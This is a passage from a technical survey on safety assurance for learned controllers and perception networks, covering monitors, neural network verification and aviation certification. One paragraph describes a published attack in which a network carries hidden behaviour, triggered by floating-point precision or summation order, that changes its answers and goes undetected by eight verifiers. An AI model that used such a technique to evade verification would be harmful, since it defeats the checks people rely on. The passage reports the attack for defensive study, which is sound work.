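*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) proposes a way to measure how often two networks detect or miss the same objects in driving images. Suppose an image contains three objects. Both networks detect the first, only one detects the second, and neither detects the third. However a designer combines the outputs, the system will detect at least one and at most two of the three objects. This measurement can help a developer choose a pair of networks, but it covers only the kinds of scene in the test images.

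### A monitor simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplying probabilities is valid. Their example is the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, which has two channels that can each shut down the reactor. The primary channel runs about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to credibly claim that it had no faults, and it was allowed to fail on up to 1 in 1,000 demands. The secondary channel is hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers might plausibly claim that it has no design faults.

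Let A be the complex channel and B the simple one. For a learned controller, B comprises the monitor, the switch and the backup. Let *p*ₐ be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and *q* the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. Then

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = *p*ₐ × *q*.

The first step holds because a perfect B never fails, and because of the pessimistic assumption that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The second step holds because B's design permanently fixes whether B is imperfect. Whether the present obstacle is hard to see affects A's chance of failing but not whether B contains a fault, so A's failure and B's imperfection are independent once *p*ₐ and *q* are known.

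If *p*ₐ and *q* are each 1 in 1,000, the bound is one failure in a million demands. For a learned monitor, *q* is practically 1, because a network with a measured error rate is known to be imperfect. The bound then equals *p*ₐ, so this argument shows no benefit from adding the monitor. Showing a benefit requires evidence about how its errors overlap with the controller's.

| Monitor | What engineers know | Joint failures per demand |
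|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 in 1,000 chance that it is imperfect | at most 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Learned | it misses 1 in 1,000 and shares the hard cases of the example above | 1 in 10,000 |
| Learned | it misses 1 in 1,000, overlap unknown | at most 1 in 1,000 |

Even these figures for the learned monitor assume that the controller gets only one attempt per demand. Repeated attempts raise the chance that the monitor misses an unsafe one.

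A monitor that is only partly learned has the same problem. Suppose a simple geometric check covers 90% of the controller's failures, and a network must catch the rest. The bound is then 1/1,000 × (0.9 × 1/1,000 + 0.1), or about 1 in 10,000, and nearly all of it comes from the 10% of failures left to the network. Bansal and colleagues make a similar distinction in their proofs. They assume that the safety layer of Perception Simplex never produces a fault within its verified domain, but drop this assumption for Synergistic Simplex, whose safety layer also uses learned lane data.

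The result for the simple monitor depends on several further assumptions:

- **Perfection concerns harm.** B must never fail to prevent the harm in question. A proof that its code meets a specification is good evidence, but a monitor with a wrong specification is still imperfect.
- **The channels share very little.** If both use one sensor, a fault in the sensor can defeat both.
- **Assessors can estimate *q*.** It expresses a degree of belief, based on proofs, reviews and tests. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible. A single failure in the final tests would raise *q* to 1, and engineers would have to replace the channel.
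- **Doubts about one channel do not spread to the other.** An assessor who sees A fail may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, and then trust B less as well.

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues return to the last of these problems in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*. Littlewood and Rushby's own remedy is to add a probability *C* that a common cause makes both channels fail, which gives a bound of about *C* + *p*ₐ*q*. British nuclear guidance recommends claiming a probability of at least 10⁻⁵ for common-cause failure. That value raises the bound in the example from 1 to 11 in a million, and further work on either channel would hardly improve it.

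### False alarms

All these calculations concern harm that the monitor fails to prevent. A monitor can also cause harm by starting the fallback when nothing is wrong. If it does so once in 1,000 hours, and one needless fallback in 10,000 hurts someone, the rate of harm is

1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 10⁻⁷ per hour.

This is a hundred times aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹, even if the learned controller never makes a mistake. To meet the limit, engineers would have to reduce false alarms to one per 100,000 hours or make the fallback so safe that only one in a million uses does harm.

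A false alarm may also come at a bad time. On 12 May 1997 the pilots of American Airlines flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main displays went blank. Littlewood and Rushby explain that a monitor had received data showing the aircraft rolling at more than 40 degrees a second. Its designers had considered this physically implausible, so the monitor was built to treat such a reading as a fault in the data system, and it triggered a reset even though the data were correct. The monitor worked as specified, but the specification was a poor test for the fault it was meant to detect, a weakness that detectors of unfamiliar inputs share.

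Suppressing false alarms can also suppress real ones. In February 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that moved the fuel had a fault and could not get its commands to the pumps. A separate monitor measured the fuel level, but the warning computer discarded its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably added this condition to avoid false alarms.

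### MCAS and the single sensor

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how much harm a protective function can do when it acts on false information. Its engines were larger and mounted further forward than on earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was high. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

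On 29 October 2018, the sensor that MCAS was using on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the pilots countered it until they lost control. All 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 failed shortly after take-off. MCAS again pushed the nose down, and 157 people died.

MCAS contained no learned component, and its code did what Boeing had specified. Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would respond promptly to an unwanted activation. But in both accidents, the faulty sensor that activated MCAS also set off a stall warning and made the airspeed readings disagree, so the pilots faced several apparent problems at once.

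The revised MCAS compares the two sensors and does not act if they disagree. Suppose each sensor falsely reads high once in 100,000 hours. With one sensor, MCAS would act needlessly at that rate. With two, it acts needlessly only if both read high together, but a fault in either one disables it, so it is disabled twice in 100,000 hours. This is acceptable on the 737 MAX because pilots can fly it without MCAS. The same design would be a poor choice for a monitor that has to stop a learned controller from flying an aircraft into the ground, since a single sensor fault would leave the controller unsupervised.

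### How often the controller needs its monitor

The number of accidents also depends on how often the monitor has to act. In a Simplex system, the learned controller creates demands on the monitor by steering the plant to the edge of the safety envelope. Littlewood and Rushby extend their result to such systems. Leaving shared faults aside, the accident rate is at most the rate of these demands multiplied by the probability *q* that the monitor is imperfect. If *q* is 1 in 1,000, the accident rate is at most one-thousandth of the demand rate.

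| The controller needs the monitor once in | Accidents per hour, at most |
|---|---|
| 10 hours | 10⁻⁴ |
| 1,000 hours | 10⁻⁶ |
| 1,000,000 hours | 10⁻⁹ |

With the simple monitor in the last row, engineers would have to show that the learned controller needs help less than once in a million hours to meet the aviation limit. This takes three million failure-free hours instead of three billion. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles could collect them in 3,000 hours each, but the network would have to stay unchanged throughout.

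A learned controller may well need help more often than the controller it replaces. Conventional controllers usually keep a fixed margin from the edge of the safe region, whereas training for speed or efficiency can reward a network for using up that margin. Results so far vary widely. The monitor overrode the pendulum agent with fixed timing in most steps, while Damare and colleagues' microgrid network never needed its backup in ordinary runs. But 100 such runs are only enough to support a claim that the network needs help in fewer than about 3 per cent of runs.

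Frequent demands help by testing the monitor. The bound assumes that an imperfect monitor fails on every demand, but engineers would soon notice those failures. If the monitor handles 3,000 demands correctly, they can argue that even if it is imperfect, it fails on fewer than about 1 in 1,000. Multiplying this by *q* = 1 in 1,000 gives roughly one failure in a million demands. A controller that needs help every ten hours would then cause about 10⁻⁷ accidents per hour, which is far better than 10⁻⁴ but still a hundred times the aviation limit.

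This extra credit applies only to demands like those in the test. Littlewood and Strigini point out that engineers cannot currently use a program's reliability in one environment to predict its reliability in another. The learned controller is part of the monitor's environment, and a retrained network may reach the edge of the envelope more often, at higher speeds or in different weather. Unless the monitor is perfect, the manufacturer has to measure the demand rate again after each retraining and repeat the tests of the monitor with the new demands.

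## Formal verification of learned components and its limits

A proof would be much better evidence than failure-free hours, because it covers every input in a stated set, including inputs that no test would reach. If engineers could prove that a learned detector never misplaces an obstacle by more than three metres, a monitor that depends on the detector could allow for that error as it does for an altimeter's. Researchers can now prove many properties of neural networks, but they cannot yet prove this error bound.

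### How a verifier works

A neural network verifier takes a network *f*, a set *X* of inputs and a property *P* of the outputs, and tries to prove that *f*(*x*) satisfies *P* for every *x* in *X*. It returns a proof, a counterexample (an input in *X* whose output violates *P*), or no answer if it runs out of time. A verifier is sound if everything it reports as proved is true, and complete if it can prove every true property given enough time.

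*X* usually contains far too many inputs to try one by one, so verifiers calculate with whole ranges. Suppose a small network tells a vehicle how much to slow down when it strays from the centre of its lane. The input *x* is the deviation, between −1 and 1 metre. The network has two neurons, and ReLU is the function that replaces negative values with zero:

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*), *h*₂ = ReLU(−*x*), *y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂.

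Engineers want to prove that the reduction *y* never exceeds 1.5 m/s. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, passes the range of *x* through the network layer by layer. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so the method bounds *y* between 0 and 2, which is too loose to prove the limit. The true maximum is 1, because one neuron responds only to deviations to the right and the other only to deviations to the left, but the method treats the neurons separately and doesn't account for this.

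Branch-and-bound search recovers it by splitting the input set. For *x* between −1 and 0, *h*₁ is zero and *y* is at most 1. For *x* between 0 and 1, *h*₂ is zero and *y* is again at most 1. Both halves satisfy the property, so the proof is complete.

A verifier can also replace the intervals with straight lines. For *x* between −1 and 1, *h*₁ is at most (1 + *x*)/2 and *h*₂ is at most (1 − *x*)/2. These bounds add up to 1, which proves the property without a split. In deeper networks the lines fit less well and the errors accumulate, so a verifier needs both linear bounds and splitting. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tools propagate linear bounds on graphics processors and split the problem where the bounds are too loose.

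### Why the exact problem is hard

If the on/off state of every ReLU neuron is fixed, the network is a linear function, and checking whether it satisfies a given property is easy. But *n* neurons can be on or off in up to 2*ⁿ* combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. A verifier that splits the problem into cases by neuron state may have to check a large share of these combinations in the worst case.

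Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A violation is quick to check once somebody has found it, but finding it can be as hard as solving a logic puzzle. Suppose a puzzle asks for true or false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*". A network can encode it with inputs between 0 (false) and 1 (true):

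- For this clause, the neuron ReLU(*c* − *a* − *b*) gives 1 if the clause is violated and 0 if it is satisfied.
- For each variable, *x* − ReLU(2*x* − 1) is zero if *x* is 0 or 1 and positive anywhere in between.

The output is the sum of all these terms, and is zero only if every input is a clear true or false and every clause is satisfied. The property "the output is always positive" is therefore false exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would also solve every such puzzle quickly, which no known method does.

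NP-completeness is a worst-case result, so it is weak evidence of how hard a particular network is to verify. VNN-COMP includes 100 networks built from random puzzles with up to 100 variables, using a construction similar to the one in the NP-completeness proof. Four tools solved all of them.

### Collision avoidance with ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones, and its neural networks are the standard test case for verifiers. The system issues one of five advisories every second: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Engineers calculated the best advisory for each situation in advance and stored the results in tables of about 4 gigabytes. Few memory chips suitable for avionics can hold that much data, so researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate the tables.

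Each network has 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the two speeds. It scores each advisory, and the system picks the one with the lowest score. There is one network for every combination of the previous advisory and the time left until the aircraft lose their vertical separation.

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties that the networks should have. One is that a network must never output "clear of conflict" for an aircraft directly ahead and approaching. Another is that "clear of conflict" must not get the worst of the five scores when an intruder is at least 17 kilometres away and very slow while the drone is very fast. Their tool found counterexamples to two of the ten properties, including the one about the distant intruder, which failed on nearly every network they tried. This failure would make the drone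 turn needlessly, so a violated property is not always dangerous.

The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and six apply to only one network each, which makes 186 cases. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 three tools decided every case with a limit of 116 seconds per case. The property holds in 139 cases and fails in 47.

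Even 186 successful proofs would leave most of the networks' behaviour unchecked. Damour and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, considered the ten properties insufficient for certification, partly because nothing links them explicitly to the system's standard. They used the table itself as the specification. They divided the input space into boxes with table entries at the corners, and for each box *B* they tried to prove that

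advisories of the network in *B* ⊆ advisories of the table in *B*.

A fast tool based on bound propagation processed the boxes in about 15 minutes. Exact tools then took two to three days on those it had left undecided.

The drone can use the network in the boxes where the proof succeeds. In the rest, it uses the original table entries, which it stores for those boxes only. During flight, a small check module finds the drone's current box and selects the network or the table. For Damour and colleagues' own networks, storing the failed boxes took only about 4 kilobytes. At 24 bytes per box, this is about 170 of the 304,000 boxes. The older networks, which were not trained for this design, needed 974 kilobytes, or about 40,000 boxes.

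The hybrid resembles a Simplex system, but its engineers decide in advance where the network may act, so the check module does not have to predict the aircraft's movement or evaluate the network's output. After retraining the network, the engineers would repeat a few days of computation instead of millions of hours of operation.

However, the result covers only a small part of the full task. Damour and colleagues considered only horizontal manoeuvres and fixed both speeds at values that they say usually represent the worst case. Letting the speeds vary would produce almost 37 billion boxes, and at the same rate the proof would take more than 600 years on the same equipment. Many computers could share the work, though, and today's tools are much faster.

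ACAS Xu is also unusually well suited to verification because its networks are tiny, their inputs are physical quantities, and a table lists the correct outputs. For most learned components, a verifier cannot prove everything engineers need to know, for four reasons. The network may be too large to analyse, nobody may be able to specify what it should do, the model of the plant may be wrong, and the deployed computer may not calculate exactly what the verifier analysed.

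### The scale of proofs in 2026

VNN-COMP measures the first gap every year. The main track in 2026 had 3,373 problems, with average time limits from about 20 seconds to 20 minutes. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, decided 3,164 of them (94 per cent), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

| Networks | Parameters | Average time limit | Decided by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
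| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 s | 36 of 45, all by counterexample |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 100 s | 177 of 200 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 min | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters is a poor measure of difficulty, as the table shows. The largest network has a perfect score, but some of its 18 problems let only a single pixel vary. The kind of network also matters, since no tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, which restrict most of their weights to +1 and −1.

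A developer could not expect 94 per cent on a new network either. Participants vote on which problems count in the main track, and several problem sets leave out cases that are too easy. On a set chosen to cover a wide range of difficulty, the winner decided 38 of 60.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this reduces its accuracy. One network in that last set sorts small photographs into ten classes. It classifies 57 per cent of them correctly, and for 35 per cent of all the photographs a verifier can also prove that changing each pixel by up to 3 per cent of its range would not alter the answer. This trade-off may be acceptable for research, but not for a camera that has to detect pedestrians.

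The National Academies judged in 2025 that verification was orders of magnitude behind current perception models, and that scaling it to give meaningful safety guarantees for foundation models was not feasible. The 2026 competition includes an object detector derived from the YOLO design, but it has a much smaller core and uses images of only 52 by 52 pixels.

The verifier also becomes part of the trusted core, because a false proof could let a dangerous network into service. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. Their totals ranged from one for the winner to 955 for an early prototype. The organisers can usually expose a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. For the small vision transformers, one tool reported proofs for all 200 problems, 77 more than the winner, and the organisers had no independent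 way to confirm them.

The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, decided 3,108 problems with no recorded errors. Its developers had the AI model Claude write it in two months. Such a tool would be easier to trust if it produced proofs that a small checker could confirm, as with the AI-written proofs of ordinary software. The organisers name producing such proofs as a long-term goal.

### What to prove about an image

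Since nobody has a formula for "pedestrian", researchers usually prove local robustness, which needs none. They take an image *x*\* that the network classifies correctly as class *c* and try to prove that

*f*_c(*x*) ≥ *f*_j(*x*) for every other class *j* and every *x* with |*xᵢ* − *x*\**ᵢ*| ≤ ε at every pixel *i*.

For the small vision transformers in the table, ε is 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale. A proof at this ε covers invisible changes that an attacker makes to a known picture. But a pedestrian who walks into the shade changes thousands of pixels by much more than one step. Even a proof for every image in the test set would leave out nearly all the images a camera will record.

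Another VNN-COMP problem set covers camera movements, which seem closer to what a robot needs, but these are only on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or a quarter of a thousandth of a degree. The winner decided 99 of the 100 problems.

The National Academies point out that real-world changes, such as different weather, often cannot be expressed as simple changes to pixels. They suggest that a generative model could learn such changes so that a verifier can cover them. One problem set in the competition applies a similar idea to an aircraft on a taxiway. Researchers joined an image generator to the network that steers by the images. The combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading error, and two numbers that represent variations in the surroundings. A verifier can then check whole ranges of positions. Nine tools solved all 60 problems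 in the set.

The proof covers every image that the generator can produce, so it does not apply to wet taxiways or fallen branches if the generator cannot produce them. Engineers no longer have to define a taxiway, but they do have to determine whether the generator is complete, which they can only do by testing.

Zheng and colleagues recommend a written contract, listing assumptions and guarantees, at the boundary between learned perception and the rest of the system. It would state, for example, how large the position error may be in given weather and how the component reports uncertainty. Engineers could then prove that the braking logic is safe if the contract holds, but the evidence that a large perception network meets the contract would still be statistical.

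### From the network to the plant

A proof about a network covers only the network's output, but harm depends on how the plant responds. To cover both, researchers can combine the controller, the equations of the plant and a safety envelope into one verification problem. One set of problems in VNN-COMP does this for simple control tasks with two to six state variables. The envelope is a learned function, and the verifier checks every state in a bounded region to see whether the controller keeps the plant inside the envelope. The best tools decided all 12 problems and found six envelopes correct and six incorrect, so this method can show whether a learned envelope is trustworthy.

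The guarantee applies to a real system only as far as the equations describe that system accurately. In another set of 80 problems, the task is to determine whether a learned controller stabilises a small drone, and two tools decided all of them. To make the task easier for the verifiers, the researchers had replaced the drone's equations with a small network trained to approximate them. To apply the proof to a real drone, someone has to bound the difference between this network and the equations, and then between the equations and the drone. The second difference can be large, and bounding it requires measurements. Jäger and colleagues' delivery robot, for example, strayed more than 11 metres from its path, although the equations kept it within one.

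The same limit applies to ACAS Xu. The hybrid agrees with the table, but Perotto (2024), in *Using Deep RL to Improve the ACAS-Xu Policy*, criticises the table's model because it forces continuous measurements into artificial steps and considers only one other aircraft, although a drone may meet several. Even a network that reproduces the table perfectly inherits these simplifications.

### Proofs and deployed arithmetic

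Most verifiers analyse a network as a function of real numbers, but a computer rounds after every operation, so its result can depend on the order in which it adds. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 has no exact representation and is rounded down to 2²⁴. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, the result is 1. If the computer subtracts 2²⁴ before it adds 1, both formats give 1.

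In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) turned this into an attack. They took a network that reads handwritten digits and added neurons that calculate sums of this kind. The results depend on the precision or the order of the calculation, and a particular result activates hidden behaviour that changes the network's answers. The network read 98.11 per cent of the digits correctly in the harmless setting and 0.11 per cent in the other. For one version, processing ten images at a time instead of one on the same graphics processor was enough to activate the hidden behaviour.

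They then gave the manipulated networks to eight verifiers, including β-CROWN, one of the methods the 2026 winner builds on. All eight missed the change in precision and the hardest of the three versions that react to the order of addition. The verifiers may have been right about the ideal network, but the deployed network was a different function.

Someone had to build these networks on purpose. In an ordinary network, rounding shifts the outputs only slightly, so it matters mainly when a property holds by a narrow margin. But a manufacturer that buys a trained network from a supplier cannot rule out manipulation just because a verifier has approved it. Accidental rounding differences also affect results in practice. If a counterexample in VNN-COMP violates the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the organisers do not count it as evidence against a tool that claims a proof, since rounding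 could explain the disagreement.

This gap is easier to close than the others. If the deployed computer always performs the same operations in the same order, a verifier can reproduce them with the same precision and rounding. Szász and colleagues also mention fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding error has a known bound. Engineers can impose such restrictions more easily on a flight computer than on a graphics processor that divides its work differently from run to run. Where engineers cannot fix the order, the verifier would have to cover every possible order, which Szász and colleagues suspect is too hard to do exactly.

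### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this kind of proof from single networks to AI systems in general. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) set out the idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their framework has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which says which effects are acceptable
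- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or a bound on the probability that it does not.

For the car in the earlier examples, the world model would be its braking equation and the specification would be that *d* stays above zero. The ambition is to do the same for tasks as open-ended as running a power grid or designing a drug.

Critics see the world model as the weak point. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, and that its conclusions apply to the physical world only as far as the model is accurate. The threats people worry about most, such as an engineered disease, involve biology and human behaviour that nobody can model in enough detail. Even if the underlying laws were known perfectly, a prediction would need measurements of the starting conditions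 that nobody can take.

Proponents reply that a model can be useful without predicting exactly what will happen. RSS, for example, assumes a limit on how hard the car ahead can brake without predicting when it will brake. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann wants models that can express both known probabilities and uncertainty that nobody can quantify. A specification could then limit the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. Ammann also proposes monitors that check during operation whether observations still fit the model.

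These replies are convincing where a few physical limits can rule out the harm. They are weaker for a disease or an economy, because a model that allows for every possibility that can't be ruled out may not permit any useful action. A monitor also helps only if it detects the mismatch in time, which it may not for the car on the wet road. The two sides are closer to agreeing on where the difficulty lies. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions.

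The largest test of the idea is a British government programme that Dalrymple founded and Ammann now directs. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding it with £59 million. According to Innovate UK's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme originally aimed to combine world models and proofs into a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents, with guarantees like those for nuclear power and passenger aviation. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams received funding to develop such guarantees for safety-critical uses.

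The programme has since changed course twice. It first dropped plans to fund a team that would train specialised AI for the task, and moved the £18 million for this work to tools for writing and checking proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general models were improving so fast that many of the necessary abilities would soon exist anyway. The programme then cancelled the second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, where ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists eight new projects worth £22 million. The first nine teams may finish their work.

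ARIA attributes its new focus to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyber defence, and Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The new focus also avoids much of the critics' objection, because a program runs on a processor whose behaviour its designers have specified, so the world model is far more accurate than any model of traffic or a patient.

Physical systems remain a later goal. Ammann's plan for them includes Simplex systems with certificates that cover the whole system. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and Ammann has left open whether it will fund another round of applications before then.

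## Certification in aviation

An aircraft can carry passengers only after a regulator has accepted the evidence that it is safe. For a learned component, the evidence can come from an assured monitor around it, a record of how developers trained and tested it, or both.

### What certification decides

A regulator certifies a specific design for stated uses. The manufacturer and the regulator first agree on the requirements. If the existing rules do not cover a feature, the regulator can add a special condition, which is a requirement written for that design. The manufacturer then supplies evidence that the design meets each requirement. Later changes to the design also need approval.

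Developers must trace software to its requirements and establish what the system does after equipment failures, invalid inputs and degraded sensor data (*What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, Military & Aerospace Electronics). Retraining a network changes its design, so the manufacturer must determine which earlier evidence still applies.

Manufacturers can take two routes: architectural containment, which leaves the network unassured, and learning assurance, which examines it.

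### Containment under ASTM F3269

The standards organisation ASTM International published F3269 in 2017 for drones with functions that conventional methods cannot assure, and a second edition followed in 2021. *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, describes the draft of the second edition, which they helped to write. The design in the draft is a Simplex architecture with an added part that checks incoming data.

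| Part | Task | Assurance required |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | does the main job, for example as a neural flight controller | none |
| Input manager | checks data before the monitor, switch and backup use them | full |
| Safety monitor | detects misbehaviour and chooses the response | full |
| Switch | connects the chosen controller | full |
| Recovery function | keeps the aircraft in a safe state | full |

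"Full" means the level that conventional software would need to do the main job. If an error in that job could destroy the aircraft, all four protective parts need level A. The recovery function may fly less efficiently than the network, but it must work safely wherever the network operates.

The complex function needs neither the DO-178C record for software nor the DO-254 record for hardware. A manufacturer could use a component from the car industry without seeing its source code. The standard also aims to let manufacturers upgrade the complex function after certification with minimal change to the certificate.

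The network may operate only where a monitor can detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function can respond. Engineers describe the network's intended scope in dimensions such as speed or sensor range, and both protections must work at every point within it. Suppose a network can fly a drone at 5 to 40 m/s, the monitor works up to 30 m/s, and the recovery function needs at least 10 m/s. The drone may then fly only between 10 and 30 m/s, unless the engineers develop a better monitor or recovery function.

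The input manager is meant to keep unassured data from corrupting the monitor. In the draft, the network's commands went straight to the monitor and the switch, and the working group was debating whether they should pass through the input manager first. Such a rule would be hard to meet for designs such as Synergistic Simplex, whose monitor uses learned lane boundaries, because engineers would need a consistency check good enough for a network's estimate to count as assured data.

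Monitors can also disagree. For example, a terrain monitor might call for a climb while a traffic monitor calls for a descent. F3269 requires the safety monitor to send the switch one unambiguous choice, and it requires designers to define the priorities but lets them decide what those are. Nagarajan and colleagues say this problem needs more research. Two monitors that each meet their specification could still cause an accident if the priority between them is wrong.

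One of the standard's examples is a cargo drone that the German Aerospace Center studied. The drone flies over unpopulated land, and if it leaves its permitted area, the protection ends the flight before the drone can reach people. This may wreck the drone, but the risk to people remains low.

Another example, from a software specialist at the FAA, is a light-aircraft autopilot that keeps learning in flight. If it attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, the recovery function takes over. The pilot is a second backup, who can disengage the autopilot or take the controls. However, a pilot who has to take over suddenly may misjudge the situation, as the crew of Air France 447 did.

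### A neural controller and the military criteria

US military aircraft have their own airworthiness criteria, collected in the handbook MIL-HDBK-516C. *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) investigated whether a neural controller could meet these criteria if its commands passed through a safety filter based on control barrier functions.

The handbook assumes that engineers can verify the controller directly. In simplified notation, its reasoning is

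*C* and *V*, therefore *P*,

where *C* stands for the verified properties of the controller, *V* for those of the vehicle, and *P* for the safety of the aircraft. With a filter, the reasoning becomes

*C*′ and *R* and *V*′, therefore *P*.

Here *R* stands for the properties of the filter, and *C*′ and *V*′ are shorter lists that should be easier to verify. For a neural network, *C* might include a safe response in every flight condition, which nobody can check completely, while *C*′ might require little more than a command in the right format.

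The researchers analysed the control-related criteria in sections 14 and 15 of the handbook, which deal with system safety and with computers and software. They found two criteria that the handbook's usual methods could not practically satisfy for a complex network.

- **Criterion 15.2.3** requires a plan for verifying all functions of the integrated system. The architecture could satisfy it without limitation, because the main requirement on the control function is to keep the aircraft within stated safety constraints, and the filter enforces those.
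- **Criterion 14.3.3** requires an evaluation of whether the software contributes to hazardous events. The architecture satisfies it only in part, for the hazards that the filter's constraints rule out. A filter that keeps the aircraft above the terrain is no evidence that the network will not fly it into another aircraft.

The researchers left Sections 4 and 6, which concern systems and control behaviour, unresolved because they ran out of time. These sections could raise further difficulties, since a controller that never violates a safety constraint could still fly too roughly or imprecisely for its mission.

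For the two difficult criteria, the researchers replaced direct verification with an assurance case, a structured argument that divides a claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. The top claim is that the combined system stays safe even when the network issues an unsafe command. Supporting it takes several further claims:

1. Every command from the network passes through the filter.
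2. The filter issues only commands that satisfy the safety constraints.
3. Its algorithm finds such a command in time.
4. The barrier functions are correct, and the filter can satisfy all of them together.

The complete argument needs 51 pieces of evidence. For the barrier functions alone, these include a specification of each safety constraint approved by the authority, limits on environmental disturbances, known delays in the controls, and an analysis of unusual cases. Engineers must also compare their model of the aircraft with a more detailed simulation. This could reveal an error like using the dry-road braking value in the rain, unless the simulation contains the same error.

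The result shows that containment still leaves a lot of work to do, even though nobody has to verify the network's decisions. It is weaker evidence that an authority would approve such an aircraft, because the researchers worked with an abstract design. Rowanhill and colleagues say that experts and regulators must vet the quality of any such argument.

### Learning assurance in Europe

EASA has developed the most detailed alternative. In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) groups AI systems by the role they leave to people.

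| Level | The system's role | The human's role |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | collects and analyses information, with no link to decisions | no direct interaction with it |
| 1 | supports a person's perception, analysis or decision | makes the decision |
| 2 | decides or acts automatically | oversees it |
| 3 | carries out operations automatically | intervenes little or not at all in real time |

These levels do not measure how bad a failure could be. A Level 1 system that only displays the runway's position can still contribute to a crash if the display is wrong and the pilot relies on it in fog. Developers therefore also need an assurance level based on how severe a failure could be, as they do for conventional software.

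EASA's first guidance, from 2021, broke the work down into many objectives. He and Schumann, in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, list those that apply to a network that estimates a taxiing drone's distance from the centreline. In outline, the developer has to:

1. define how the system will operate, and assess its safety
2. record which operating conditions determined the choice of data, and check that the labels are correct
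3. describe the model, and show that others could reproduce the training
4. give a quantified guarantee of how well the model works on data it has not seen, and evaluate it on a separate test set
5. assess how later optimisation, such as storing the weights with fewer digits, affects the model.

The data objectives address the problem that training data serve as the specification. In the taxiing example, one set of training images came from ordinary runs down the runway and did not cover a drone entering the runway halfway along. The developers would have to decide whether the drone will ever do this and, if so, collect more images.

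Good results for the network alone are neither necessary nor sufficient for a safe system. He and Schumann compared two networks, one with a small bias on one side of the centreline and the other with large errors far from it on the other side. The simulated drone steered satisfactorily with both networks because its controller could tolerate the errors in their estimates. With a less tolerant controller, the drone might have left the runway.

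Even a thorough process cannot demonstrate the failure rates of level A. A network that makes no mistakes on 30,000 independent test images could still, at 95 per cent confidence, make up to 3.6 errors an hour when it processes ten images a second. Many of those errors may do no harm, but showing this requires evidence about the rest of the system.

EASA's 2021 guidance treats containment as a supplement to learning assurance and explainability. Applicants must determine whether their evidence from these two is sufficient, and add safety risk mitigation if it is not. He and Schumann propose a monitor based on F3269 for this purpose. If one of the two networks performs badly, the monitor first tries the other, and it switches to an assured fallback only if neither is suitable.

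This keeps the drone working normally for longer, but it complicates the safety argument. The monitor selects a network based partly on where that network did well in simulation, so it could select the wrong one if the real runway differs from the simulator. The final fallback does not have this weakness, provided the monitor starts it in time.

### How far a monitor can lower the requirements

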